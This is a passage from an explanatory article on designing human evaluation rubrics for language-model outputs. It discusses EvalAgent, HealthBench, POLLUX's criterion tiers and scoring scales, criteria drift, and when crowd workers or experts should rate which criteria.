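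This is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. With five people per group in each field, the study can show that the groups think differently, but not how often. The models had short, plain instructions and date from 2024, so current ones might write better criteria. Most importantly, the study did not test whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable scores, or whether the staged procedure works in practice.

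### Criteria that are relevant but not obvious

People often leave requirements out of a prompt. Someone who asks for help with an academic talk may not mention that it needs a compelling opening and a takeaway, perhaps because they think this is obvious or don't know it themselves. Models that write criteria from the prompt alone mostly miss such requirements.

*EvalAgent* finds criteria the way a beginner might, by looking for advice online. For each prompt, a language model writes search queries about the kind of text, such as one for the key parts of an academic talk. It scores the pages it finds for expertise and relevance, keeps the best five for each query, and extracts their advice. Another step combines the advice, rewrites it as criteria for that prompt, and ranks them by relevance.

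*EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague et al., 2025) compared the resulting criteria with other lists. Human raters scored each criterion from 1 to 3 for how useful it was in assessing a response, and judged whether it was obvious from the prompt. A model also checked how many of the criteria GPT-4o's first response already met.

| Where the criteria came from | Average number per prompt | Judged obvious | Usefulness (1 to 3) | Already met by GPT-4o |
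|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the prompt into its stated demands | 6 | 96% | 2.94 | 79% |
| Asking a model for a long list | 30 | 78% | 2.67 | 65% |
| *EvalAgent*, from web advice only | 22 | 58% | 2.46 | 57% |
| People | 9 | 73% | 2.69 | 78% |

The raters found the less obvious criteria less useful on average. This is partly to be expected, because a response that ignores a stated demand has failed even if it does other things well. Some of the unusual criteria are also odd. One was that the response should include relevant emojis, which only one of three raters found obvious. Another was that it should include charts, which the models in the study could not draw. But a criterion that nearly every response meets can't separate good responses from each other, and the criteria from web advice best avoided this problem. When GPT-4o revised its responses, it met about 90% of these criteria,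 so most of them described improvements it could make.

Wadhwa and her co-authors also counted how many criteria written or approved by people each method recovered, across three sets of writing prompts. The web advice alone recovered 50%, and 30 criteria that a model wrote without searching recovered 62%. Combining the two recovered 74%, but a model told to write 60 criteria reached 69%, so most of the gain came from the longer list. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the criteria and decided whether they matched the human ones, which may have biased the matching in their favor.

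Designers can best use this method to produce a long list of candidate criteria for experts to prune, since deleting a poor suggestion is quicker than thinking of a good one. But if the experts read the list before writing their own, they may stop looking for criteria it lacks.

### A separate list for every prompt

Each of the dietitians' criteria applied to one prompt, and so did each of *EvalAgent*'s. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this approach on a large scale, with 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do. A model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the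 points earned as a share of the points available.

Using HealthBench's format, a lawyer might give the court ruling 10 points for ordering the landlord to return the deposit, 4 for explaining why ordinary wear is not damage, and −8 for citing a law that doesn't exist. Anyone can check the first in a few seconds. POLLUX would ask a lawyer to judge the ruling's "consistency with real-world facts" on a scale from 0 to 2, which requires knowing the facts and deciding how serious a mistake is. When criteria are written for a single prompt, the expert who writes them does this work once, and cheaper raters or a model can then apply them to every response.

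Writing separate criteria for each prompt is worthwhile when many models will answer the same prompts. It is a poor choice for a single comparison of two models, because the designer has to pay an expert to write criteria for every prompt before rating begins. POLLUX used 66 criteria for its 2,100 prompts. With as many criteria per prompt as HealthBench, it would have needed more than 20,000.

The separate lists also make results harder to summarize. Since no two conversations have the same list, an average score doesn't show what a model is bad at. HealthBench therefore assigns each criterion to one of five qualities, such as accuracy or communication, and each conversation to one of seven themes, such as emergencies. These labels revealed weaknesses that good averages had hidden. The leading models of early 2025 had doubled their average score within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical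 Domain* reports that their worst-case scores were a third lower and that they remained unreliable in emergencies and in asking for missing information.

A list written in advance can also penalize a good response that the list's author did not foresee. For example, a ruling might favor the tenant on a ground that the lawyer who wrote the list never considered, and lose the points for the expected ground. Under POLLUX's broad criteria, the rater can accept such a ruling.

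For "depth of elaboration", POLLUX took a middle way, using one criterion for all prompts but adding special instructions for certain task types. When the task is to write a question about a text, for example, the rater gives 0 to a question that asks when a contract takes effect if the text states the date. A question about the total length of several stages gets 1, because the reader has to add them up, and a question about which of several solutions is best, and why, gets 2. The scores share a name across tasks, and the rater doesn't have to guess what depth means for a question.

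### When grading changes the criteria

People need criteria to grade responses, but grading responses changes their idea of what the criteria should be, as it did for the dietitians who discovered the importance of clear wording. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024, and Szymanski's team found it in both fields it studied. Participants added about as many criteria after reading the responses as they had written before, so their first lists were far from complete.

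Some of the later criteria came from mistakes in the responses. One dietitian, who had already asked for responses to avoid certain diets, added the paleo diet and carb cycling to the list after a response recommended them. Other criteria came from appealing features. Experts and models began to ask for headings and bullet points after seeing responses that used them. When one response opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian made that a requirement. The three groups' criteria became more alike after the groups had read the same responses.

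Two explanations of why criteria drift as people read responses lead to opposite advice. If the responses teach people to consider things they had not thought of, a designer should show them as many as possible. But if people adopt the habits of whatever they have just read, their criteria will favor the models that produced the responses. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a program learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on anything else. Both clearly happen. For example, a rule against recommending a harmful diet applies to any model's responses, while a preference for bullet points may reflect only the responses that participants read.

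By reading model outputs, the POLLUX experts found a problem that they could not have found by thinking about the prompts. Before the main rating began, they read 720 responses, in which 20 models had each answered the same 36 prompts. A single story often seemed creative, but the stories shared the same clichés. Many scenes of a couple quarrelling, for example, had rain outside the window and whitened knuckles. An expert who had read only one of these stories could have given it a high score for creativity.

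Drift does the most damage when it happens during the main rating. If a lawyer decides after 200 rulings that a missing date is a serious fault, the first 200 have higher scores than the rest for no good reason, and any model whose responses came early benefits. A designer can limit the damage in a few ways:

- Have the experts write and save a first list before they see any responses.
- Let them revise it on a trial batch from models that are not part of the comparison, and ask of each new criterion whether it would have made sense without that batch.
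- Fix the list before the main rating starts, and put the responses in random order.
- If a change proves unavoidable later, have raters go back and score the earlier responses again on that criterion.

The last of these can be expensive, which is a good reason to make the trial batch large and varied.

### Do the criteria measure different things?

If two criteria measure the same quality, raters do the work twice and the quality counts double in the total. Martynov and colleagues tried to prevent this with their votes on pairs. After the rating, they also calculated Spearman's correlation between the scores on different criteria, which is 0 when the scores show no tendency to rise together and 1 when both criteria rank the responses identically. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.13, which they take as evidence that the criteria do not overlap.

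That is remarkably low. One reason could be that the scores leave little room for a correlation. Many POLLUX criteria have averages close to the maximum of 2, such as 1.99 for the absence of excessive repetition and 1.93 for safety. Suppose that a share p of responses loses a point on one criterion, a larger share q loses a point on another, and nobody loses more than one. The correlation is highest when every response that fails the rarer test also fails the other, and it then equals

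√( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

If 1% of responses are repetitive and 30% contain speech errors, the correlation between the two criteria can be at most 0.15, even if every repetitive response also has speech errors. For criteria like these, a correlation below 0.13 is almost no evidence of independence.

But this can't explain the whole result, because other criteria have widely spread scores. "General impression" has an average of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 0.76, and creativity and depth of elaboration vary nearly as much. A rater's general impression presumably depends on a response's depth, accuracy or language. With a correlation of 0.13, one criterion accounts for 0.13², or 1.7%, of the variation in another. A response had about 16 criteria on average, so if the other 15 barely overlapped, together they would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the general impression.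 Either people's impressions depend mostly on things that the 66 criteria leave out, or the criteria are more closely related than a correlation of 0.13 suggests.

Noise in the ratings lowers correlations too. If only a fifth of the variation in each of two scores reflects the quality of the responses and the rest is chance, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.12. That much noise would be a worse problem for POLLUX than overlapping criteria. The ratings are public, so anyone who plans to reuse the criteria can recalculate the correlation for each pair, leaving out criteria whose scores are bunched at the top.

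The averages for whole models tell a different story. Here are two of the criteria that the researchers exempted from merging:

| Model | General impression | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.499 | 1.591 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.499 | 1.545 |
| GPT-4o | 1.346 | 1.393 |
| GigaChat | 1.291 | 1.320 |
| T-Pro | 1.199 | 1.288 |
| YandexGPT | 1.195 | 1.243 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.193 | 1.303 |

Across the seven models, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is 0.97, so a designer who only wants to rank models could drop one of the two criteria and lose very little. The 0.97 is compatible with the 0.13 because differences between models make up only about 3% of the variation in individual scores. Someone looking for faults in individual responses might still want both criteria.

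A rater's bad impression on one criterion can also lower their scores on unrelated criteria, as happened in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. POLLUX has some protection against this because different panels scored different groups of criteria, so an editor's irritation at the grammar can't affect a lawyer's score for terminology. The criterion descriptions also help, for example by instructing raters scoring depth of elaboration to ignore padding, which has its own criterion. Within a panel, though, the same person could score several criteria for one response, so impressions could still spread.

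A high correlation between two criteria in a trial batch isn't enough reason to merge them. Grammar and clarity scores may rise together because the same raters let one influence the other, or because models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. To find out, a designer can give the two criteria to separate groups of raters. If the correlation disappears, the raters were confusing two qualities, and they need clearer descriptions or separate tasks. If it remains, the qualities do go together, and the designer can drop one unless the evaluation needs to catch the rare response that is good on one and bad on the other, such as a contract with flawless grammar and an unclear payment date.

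## Sorting criteria into tiers and writing their scales

Few criteria suit every response. Raters can judge the rhymes in a sonnet, for example, but a physics solution needs criteria such as correct units of measurement. POLLUX groups criteria into tiers. All the criteria in a tier apply under the same condition, so a designer who knows a prompt's task type and style of writing can tell which criteria to use. Each criterion also needs a scale and a rubric that ties every point on the scale to something a rater can see in the response.

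### The five tiers

| Tier | Applies to | Count in the text | Named in the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | every response | 2 | 2 |
| General | every response | 8 | 6 |
| Domain-specific | responses in one style of writing | 13 | 13 |
| Task-specific | responses to one kind of request | 40 | 32 |
| Subjective | every response | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 68, given as 66 | 58 |

Martynov and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the task-specific criteria as well as the general ones. Their total of 66 is right if there are six general criteria and 40 task-specific ones, but their tables name only 32 task-specific criteria, and they don't account for the other eight. Anyone reusing the scheme from the tables therefore has 58 criteria.

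The two critical criteria establish whether a response can be scored at all. On one, the rater gives a 1 if the response is unreadable because it loops, is full of stray symbols, is entirely in the wrong language or merely copies the prompt. On the other, the rater gives a 1 if the response is a stock refusal instead of an answer. Either problem makes the other scores pointless, so these criteria act as gates. Without the refusal gate, a one-line refusal could earn full marks for spelling, repetition and padding, which would distort those scores. Refusals were rare overall, with an average of 0.02, but GigaChat's average was 0.077, or about one rating in 13, against 0.002 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

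The refusal criterion has a weakness, though. A refusal may be the best answer to the thirty prompts meant to elicit something harmful, but under the rubric a stock refusal leaves nothing to evaluate, so the model gets no credit for safety. A designer could add a question about whether the refusal was justified and let raters score justified refusals.

The general criteria cover faults that can occur in any text. One measures how much of the request the response carried out, regardless of how well. It gets 0 for less than half of the requirements, 1 for at least half but not all, and 2 for all of them. Others cover repetition, stray characters or foreign words, and speech errors, which are poor choices or combinations of words. "Literacy" covers spelling, punctuation and grammar, with 0 for two or more mistakes, 1 for one and 2 for none.

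Counting mistakes makes literacy easy to score, but it penalizes long responses. Suppose a model makes mistakes at random, averaging one every 200 words. A 40-word poem will contain two or more mistakes about 2% of the time, and a 600-word report about 80% of the time. The poem will usually score 2 and the report 0, even though the model makes mistakes at the same rate in both.

This may have affected the results. The average for literacy is only 0.57. Martynov and colleagues also had raters score human-written answers to 140 of the prompts, and even these averaged 0.93. YandexGPT has by far the highest average, 1.56. It may write better Russian, but its responses may also be shorter, since it has the lowest average for depth of elaboration. Counting mistakes per hundred words would show whether length explains its higher score.

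The remaining general criterion, "initiative", fits its tier poorly. It rewards responses that ask questions or make suggestions to keep the conversation going, which is welcome in a chat about holiday plans but would make a court ruling worse. The human-written answers averaged 0.07 for initiative and most models scored even lower, probably because most of the prompts gave no reason to show any.

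The domain-specific tier has criteria such as genre, terminology, creativity, coherence, citing sources and consistency with real-world facts. It adds a separate rubric for each style. For consistency with facts, a lawyer checks dates, sums and statutes, and a scientist also checks whether the methods suit the field. For literature, the criterion applies only to documentary, historical or biographical writing and to prompts that require accuracy about a period. If the model is playing a cartoon cat, the facts have to match the cat's fictional world.

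Genre rubrics are the longest. The journalism rubric covers fourteen genres and gives a typical length and structure for most of them. For example, a news brief should have 500 to 2,000 characters, and an analytical article at least 10,000. This lets two journalists apply the same standard to a press release even if their newspapers have different habits.

Task-specific criteria measure whether a response serves the purpose of a particular kind of request. Examples are the quality of the rhymes in a poem, the correctness of units in a physics solution, and whether a translation keeps the tone of the original. These criteria can separate models that score similarly on general ones. The seven models' averages range from 1.96 to 2.00 for the absence of excessive repetition, but from 0.03 (T-Pro) to 1.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for rhyme quality.

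The five subjective criteria are clarity, attractive formatting, naturalness, usefulness and general impression. They can reveal faults that nobody thought to list, and they show which of the listed faults readers care about. For example, the human-written answers averaged only 0.43 for formatting, while the models averaged between 0.93 and 1.24. Yet the human answers had the highest average for general impression, 1.52, so plain formatting doesn't seem to have bothered readers much.

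### The full list for one prompt

Suppose the prompt asks for a sonnet about a lighthouse keeper. Its style is literature and its task type is writing a literary text. A designer can use the published rubrics to put together the following list.

| Tier | Criteria for the sonnet |
|---|---|
| Critical | Unreadable output; refusal |
| General | Meeting the request; literacy; speech errors; repetition; stray characters; initiative |
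| Domain-specific | Genre; coherence; creativity; depth of elaboration; absence of padding |
| Task-specific | Rhyme; meter |
| Subjective | Clarity; formatting; naturalness; usefulness; general impression |

That makes about twenty criteria. If the sonnet were about a real shipwreck, the rater might add consistency with facts. For a court ruling, the thirteen criteria in the critical, general and subjective tiers would stay the same. The lawyers' criteria for terminology, sources and facts would replace rhyme and meter, as well as creativity, which has no rubric for legal texts. Coherence would stay, but raters would use a legal rubric to judge whether the conclusions follow from the arguments.

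A list like this can look more complete than it is. The literary genre rubric defines a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables, but it names the sonnet only as a special form, without saying that it has fourteen lines. A panel of literary scholars can be expected to know this, but a designer who gave the same rubric to other raters would need to add that detail.

For many responses, the raters also seem to have used fewer criteria than the scheme assigns. The average response had about fifteen, and thirteen of those apply to every response. That leaves about two for style and task type, compared with seven for the sonnet, though some task types may need very few.

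### Criteria that fit two tiers

The relevance of safety depends on the prompt. It matters for the thirty prompts that invite harm and for some others, such as requests for medical advice, but has little bearing on most fables. POLLUX classifies safety as domain-specific, although a dangerous suggestion is just as bad in a news article as in a chat. A company testing a medical assistant should make safety a critical criterion, because clear wording and a friendly tone can't make up for advice to take a fatal dose.

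Literacy is a general criterion because every text has spelling and grammar, but it needs an editor to score it. The same is true of speech errors. A criterion's tier therefore determines when it applies, and the designer has to decide separately who rates it.

Factual accuracy appears in two tiers under three names: a domain-specific criterion for consistency with real-world facts, a task-specific one for scientific credibility, and another task-specific one for the translation panel. This is reasonable if raters score each response on only one of them. If they score a response on two, a single wrong date lowers its score twice.

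A designer can usually place a doubtful criterion by asking these questions in order:

- If a response fails this criterion, are its other scores still worth having? If not, the criterion is critical.
- Can two reasonable readers disagree about it without either being mistaken? If so, it is subjective.
- Does it apply to every text, with the same rubric? If so, it is general.
- Does it apply to a whole style of writing, or need a different rubric for each style? If so, it is domain-specific. If it only makes sense for one kind of request, it is task-specific.

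By this test, initiative would become task-specific, since it is a quality of conversation. Clarity would be harder to place. POLLUX classifies it as subjective, but an editor could write a rubric for it that deducts points for unexplained jargon.

### The 0/1/2 scale

The critical criteria have a yes/no scale. Martynov and colleagues score the rest as 0 (inadequate), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (excellent). They argue that raters understand three levels without much interpretation, and that the individual scales can be coarse because a long list of criteria already captures the finer differences.

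Their argument that three levels are enough to identify the correct ranking of the models is weaker, because no independent ranking exists to check it against. In their averages by task type, YandexGPT (1.391) and T-Pro (1.390) are also practically tied.

Some criteria don't follow the stated scale. The science and mathematics panel describes scales that run to 2 or 3, and the published averages and standard deviations confirm this. On a scale from 0 to 2, scores with an average of m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(2 − m)). For "correctness of the solution", the average is 1.54, so the limit is 0.84, but the standard deviation is 0.96, so some responses must have scored above 2. For "correctness of units", the average is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.37, which matches a yes/no scale, since √(0.84 × 0.16) is 0.37. An average of 0.84 is therefore good for units but would be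 poor for literacy. A designer who mixes scales should publish the maximum next to each average.

The middle score means different things in different panels. The scientists gave 1 to a text that needs changes but not complete reworking. The editors gave 1 for literacy to a text with exactly one mistake. The literature panel reserved 2 for originality and linguistic variety, so a competent but ordinary story gets 1, while a competent but ordinary business letter can get 2. Averages for the same style are still comparable between models, but a model that averages 1.2 for literature and 1.5 for law isn't necessarily better at law.

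### One complete rubric

Martynov and colleagues published a picture of the page their raters used, which shows the rubric for "depth of elaboration". This is a condensed translation of the rubric.

| Part of the rubric | Content |
|---|---|
| What to judge | How fully the response works out its subject, given what the user asked for |
| If the task is to analyze a text | Look for hidden meanings, context, the structure of the text, and comparison with other sources |
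| If the task is to write a question about a text | Judge how much thought the question demands |
| Warnings | Ignore padding, because a text can be both deep and padded. Some tasks need no depth; mark these "not applicable" |
| Score 0 | The response does the task but is superficial |
| Score 1 | The level of detail is acceptable, but depth or detail is missing |
| Score 2 | The response is excellently worked out, with as much analysis and detail as the task needs |
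| Comment | Explain the score: briefly if all is well, in detail if points were lost |

The three score descriptions are nearly circular, since "superficial" just means lacking depth, so the rubric depends on its worked examples. One set, for questions about a contract, appears in the previous section. Another covers reviews of a press release about a Russian alternative to Zoom. The review scored 0 calls the release uninteresting and says lessons are better in a classroom. The one scored 1 calls the platform a good step but asks for more information. The one scored 2 mentions the wish to be independent of foreign platforms and the pandemic, compares the product with Zoom, and describes how the release is organized.

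These examples make the standard much clearer, but the worst review is also the shortest and most hostile, and the best is the longest and most favorable. A rater could wrongly conclude that long, positive reviews are deep. Adding a short, hostile review that deserves a 2 and a long, friendly one that deserves a 0 would prevent this.

The page also shows an expert's comment on an appeal court's ruling in a sports dispute. The expert writes that the ruling should be several times longer, because it gives too little of the facts, each side's arguments and the court's reasons. The expert accepts that the style is right for a court, but adds that the formatting is faulty and that the model overlooked the special rules that govern sports disputes. Those two complaints belong under other criteria. The expert may have mentioned them only to be thorough, but if these faults lowered the depth score,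 the response lost points for them twice.

### "Not applicable" and written reasons

Raters are instructed to mark a criterion as not applicable only as a last resort. The individual rubrics list the typical cases. Literacy doesn't apply if the user asked for text in the style of a five-year-old, and creativity doesn't apply in journalism or science unless the prompt calls for it.

Without a "not applicable" option, a model's average depends on how raters handle responses that the criterion doesn't apply to. Suppose raters score 100 responses for citing sources, but only 40 need sources, and those 40 average 0.5. If the raters skip the other 60, the model's average is 0.5. If they give them 2 because nothing is wrong, it is 1.4, and if they give them 0 because there are no citations, it is 0.2.

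A "not applicable" option causes a problem when two raters disagree about whether a criterion applies. One lawyer may give a letter 0 for not citing the statute, while another thinks no citation is needed and marks "not applicable". If the analyst drops the second mark, the disagreement disappears from the data. Designers can avoid most such cases by deciding beforehand which criteria apply to each prompt, as POLLUX does with its tiers, and leaving "not applicable" for the exceptions. Counting these marks for each criterion also helps, because a criterion that raters often skip is probably in the wrong tier.

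POLLUX also requires a written reason in Russian for every score, with at least two words, or one for a perfect score. The reasons average 9.8 words and are longer when there is more to explain, from about four words for the absence of repetition to 23 for literacy, where editors list the mistakes. Four of the researchers read a random 1% of the reasons and judged that 93.4% contained enough evidence for the score.

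Raters need time to write reasons for their scores, but the reasons show why a response lost points and are the quickest way to find faults in a rubric. If raters keep mentioning formatting in their comments on depth, the rubric needs another warning against counting formatting as depth. A designer with a small budget could ask for reasons for every score in the trial batch and, after that, only for scores below the maximum.

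### Three points, more points or many yes/no questions

Many evaluations use a Likert scale, on which raters choose one of several ordered answers (often five), for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". More points allow finer distinctions. Rounding a score to the nearest point adds roughly s²/12 to its variance, where s is the distance between points. On a range from 0 to 2, this adds 0.083 with three points, 0.021 with five and 0.009 with seven.

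If a criterion's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a three-point scale (a variance of 0.36), changing to five points would cut the variance to about 0.30. That makes the average as precise as 21% more prompts would. Seven points would give a gain of about 26%, so most of the benefit comes from the first two extra points. The formula is rough when scores cluster at the top of the scale, and it assumes that raters use the additional points consistently. If the finer choice makes raters inconsistent enough to add more than 0.06 to the variance, five points are worse than three.

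The newest evidence on consistency comes from model judges rather than people. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), language models scored texts on scales of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points, some allowing only whole points and others any value in between, as a slider does. Changing the scale's design moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average, and about one text in five ended up in a different category. Switching between whole points and continuous values moved scores by 0.146 of the scale's length on the 3-point scale and by 0.078 on the 21-point scale.

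Rounding could explain most of the shift on the three-point scale, since rounding evenly spread continuous scores to three points moves them by 0.125 on average. Rounding to 21 points moves them by only 0.0125, so most of the 0.078 shift on that scale must come from the models judging differently when the format changes. Longer scales didn't make the categories more stable either, as between 18.2% and 20.1% of texts changed category at every scale length. People may react differently to a change of format, but an evaluation that uses model judges alongside human raters should give both the same scale.

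Human raters often leave part of a long scale unused. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), three senior researchers judged invented conversations about cyberbullying. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.509 on a yes/no question and very low on the Likert questions. The study attributes the low Likert values to skew, since chance-corrected agreement is low when nearly all the answers are 4 or 5. With an index designed for skewed ratings, agreement was between 0.787 and 0.917.

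The second index may give too high a score. In its simplest form, such an index is calculated as if raters who guess pick all five points equally often, and so agree 20% of the time. Two raters who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would agree half the time and score (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.375, without reading the outputs. If everyone uses only two of the five points, the scale also distinguishes no more than a yes/no question would.

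A three-point scale can shrink to two points in the same way. Martynov and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 largely avoided the middle score of 1 when they rated outputs. Adding points in the middle of the scale would also change little for the many criteria whose human averages are close to 2. Splitting the top score would help more, for example by separating a ruling that a court could issue as it stands from one that a judge would consider exemplary.

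Replacing a scale with several yes/no questions removes the need to decide where one level ends and the next begins. *VideoWeaver* (2026), a study of AI systems that make long videos, used yes/no questions because raters may draw the line between "slightly" and "moderately" coherent in different places. Three people labeled 200 videos on each quality and were unanimous on 67% of the judgements. This is well above the 25% expected from chance, but two raters still disagreed about 22% of the time on average. The study used the yes/no answers only to find faults, and had people rank the videos to decide which system was best.

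*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports better results for narrower questions. It cites Mallinar and colleagues (2026), who significantly improved agreement between raters by splitting Likert rubrics into fine-grained yes/no criteria and keeping only the most relevant ones for each prompt. HealthBench's physicians also wrote their criteria as yes/no checks.

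The appeal-court ruling shows how a designer could make such a list. The expert's comment on it contains at least four possible questions:

- Does the ruling set out the facts in detail?
- Does it give both sides' arguments?
- Does it explain the court's reasons?
- Does it apply the special rules for sports disputes?

Counting the yes answers gives a total from 0 to 4, which is finer than a 0/1/2 scale, and the individual answers show which part is missing. But the total treats all four parts as equally important, and the list needs rewriting for a different kind of dispute. A checklist also works badly for qualities that nobody can break into parts. For example, a poem could pass a dozen checks for fresh images and varied rhythm and still be dull.

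The survey also describes SedarEval, a scheme that records points for correct content and deductions for errors separately. Suppose one ruling reaches the right result but cites an invented statute, and another reaches the wrong result by sound reasoning. Both might get 1 on a three-point scale. Recording points and deductions separately lets the designer see that the first needs its citations checked and the second needs a new conclusion.

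Fewer experiments have tested the number of scale points with human raters than with models. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had twelve graduate students each score the same 150 items on three scales. Scores from people and models agreed best on the scale from 0 to 5. This is useful for anyone who wants to replace human raters with a model, but it doesn't show that people judge most accurately on that scale. The students could give fractions, so a rater using the 0–5 scale had many more than six options. The experiment therefore compares ranges more than numbers of points.

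When people rate several criteria, a three-point scale with a worked example for each point is a sensible default. Yes/no questions suit criteria that a rater can check, such as units or required sections, and five points suit a criterion if raters in the trial batch hesitate between neighboring scores. A designer can test the choice of scale by copying the experiment's layout, in which every rater scored the same items on every scale, one scale at a time, with the order of scales and items randomized. With five raters, 50 responses and two scales, this test takes 500 ratings per criterion, or about 26 hours at POLLUX's pace of 3.1 minutes a rating, so it is practical only for the few most important criteria.

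## Dividing the criteria between crowd workers and experts

A crowd worker can see that a court ruling repeats a paragraph, but probably won't notice that it relies on a repealed law. Experts are harder to find than crowd workers, so a designer should save them for the criteria that crowd workers can't judge. Martynov and colleagues chose the raters for each POLLUX criterion on roughly this principle. Several other studies gave the same texts to experts and to people without training in the field, and their results show how far the principle holds.

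### How POLLUX assigns criteria to panels

| Who rates | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Repetition, stray characters, initiative, clarity, formatting, naturalness |
| Editors | Literacy, speech errors |
| The expert panel responsible for the task | Meeting the request |
| Expert panels for each field | The 45 domain-specific and task-specific criteria in the published tables |
| Crowd workers together with an expert panel | Unreadable output, refusal, usefulness, general impression |

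The field panels have narrow duties. For example, only the literature panel rates rhyme and meter, and only the translators judge whether a translation keeps the tone of the original. If several panels could rate a response, it goes to the one that best fits the style of the prompt, so lawyers rate a summary of a legal text and journalists rate a summary of a news report.

Martynov and colleagues also describe a simpler division, in which crowd workers and editors share the general criteria, and crowd workers and experts share all the subjective ones. The detailed list is more likely to be right, because it names a panel for every criterion and explains the exceptions. Literacy, speech errors and meeting the request apply to every response, just as repetition does, but the researchers gave them to experts because judging them takes specialized knowledge. They divided the criteria by whether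 a person without training could see the fault. Anyone can spot a paragraph that appears twice, but many native speakers would overlook a misplaced comma. If a prompt asks for a lease with "the usual protections for the tenant", it takes a lawyer to tell whether the lease includes them all.

Crowd workers helped score only ten of the 58 criteria in the tables. But those ten apply to every response, and the average response had about fifteen criteria, so crowd workers helped score most of them.

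The crowd panel was supposed to show how ordinary users see the responses. The researchers published profiles of six crowd raters: three data annotators, an IT specialist, a food technologist, and someone who works as both an editor and a nurse. Five live in Oryol and the sixth elsewhere in the region. The panel gave about 207,000 ratings, three per response on each of the six criteria that only crowd workers rated. Even at one minute per rating, a third of the average time, six people would have needed 575 hours each. Either the panel was larger than the profiles suggest, or the raters chosen to represent ordinary users had each read thousands of responses.

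Martynov and colleagues write that ordinary users care about clarity and a natural tone, while experts may focus on technical accuracy. They give no scores to support this and don't compare the two groups' scores on the same responses. Their published averages combine both groups. Readers could compare the two groups on the four shared criteria if the public data show which group gave each rating.

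Averaging crowd and expert ratings together can hide disagreement between the two groups. Suppose three crowd workers and two experts rate each response for usefulness. Model A averages 1.8 with the crowd and 0.8 with the experts, and model B averages 1.2 and 1.7. Both models average 1.4 across all five raters, although A's responses appeal to readers but contain faults that experts object to, while B's are sound but less appealing.

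Usefulness and general impression also have the lowest agreement scores of all the criteria, 0.73 and 0.71. The researchers call both extremely subjective, but these are the only subjective criteria that crowd workers and experts rated together, so some of the disagreement may be between the two groups.

### Errors that lay raters miss

Researchers had reasons to distrust crowd ratings before chat models became popular. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared how English teachers and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rated stories by people and by a language model. Only the teachers could tell the two kinds of story apart by quality, although the workers did better when they saw a model's story next to a human one.

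In the same year Freitag and colleagues, in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in the best entries to a machine translation competition. The translators ranked the entries substantially differently from crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts from seven fields to compare long answers and explain their choices. The experts paid attention to how complete an answer was. The study had no lay raters, so it doesn't show whether lay people overlook completeness.

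Crowd workers who miss errors score models too generously, and they can also rank the models in the wrong order if they miss a larger share of one model's errors than another's. The experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo suggests that the share varies, because their crowd workers missed more factual errors in confidently worded responses. Suppose model A writes confidently and makes a factual error in 20% of its responses, and workers catch 40% of those errors. Model B writes cautiously and makes one in 15% of its responses, and workers catch 70%. The workers will report errors in 8% of A's responses and 10.5% of B's, so A will appear more accurate than B even though it makes more errors.

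A study of medical advice, *But it sounded confident*, seems to contradict this. Its lay participants often recognized inaccurate advice, accuracy affected their trust more than anything else, and a confident or tentative tone made little difference. But the participants tended to see the chatbot as confident whichever tone it used. The tentative wording may have been too weak to notice, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about responses that readers do find hesitant.

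In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about medicines, each with one answer by a physician and one by ChatGPT. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, choosing the physician's in 69, 68 and 70 pairs, but agreed much less on which answers contained factual errors.

| Evaluator | Physicians' answers with an error | ChatGPT's answers with an error |
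|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4 (5.7%) | 32 (45.7%) |
| Advanced | 5 (7.1%) | 23 (32.9%) |
| Expert | 12 (17.1%) | 39 (55.7%) |

The beginner found a third as many faulty answers as the expert among those written by physicians, and four fifths as many among ChatGPT's. By the beginner's count, ChatGPT made errors eight times as often as the physicians, but by the expert's count it was a little over three times as often. The beginner may have trusted the physicians' style, or the physicians' mistakes may have been subtler. Because the study has only one verdict per answer at each level of experience, it can't separate the effect of experience from the habits of three individuals. Still, the pattern suggests that inexperienced raters may be unsuitable for estimating how often a model is wrong, even if they reliably choose the better of two answers.

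Lay raters probably have the most trouble noticing what a response leaves out. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians checked answers from four chatbots, each on questions close to their own specialty. They looked for faults such as advice on giving up alcohol that doesn't mention the physical dangers of withdrawal, or advice on a child's fever that doesn't say a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a lay rater who doesn't know what is missing has no reason to mark it down.

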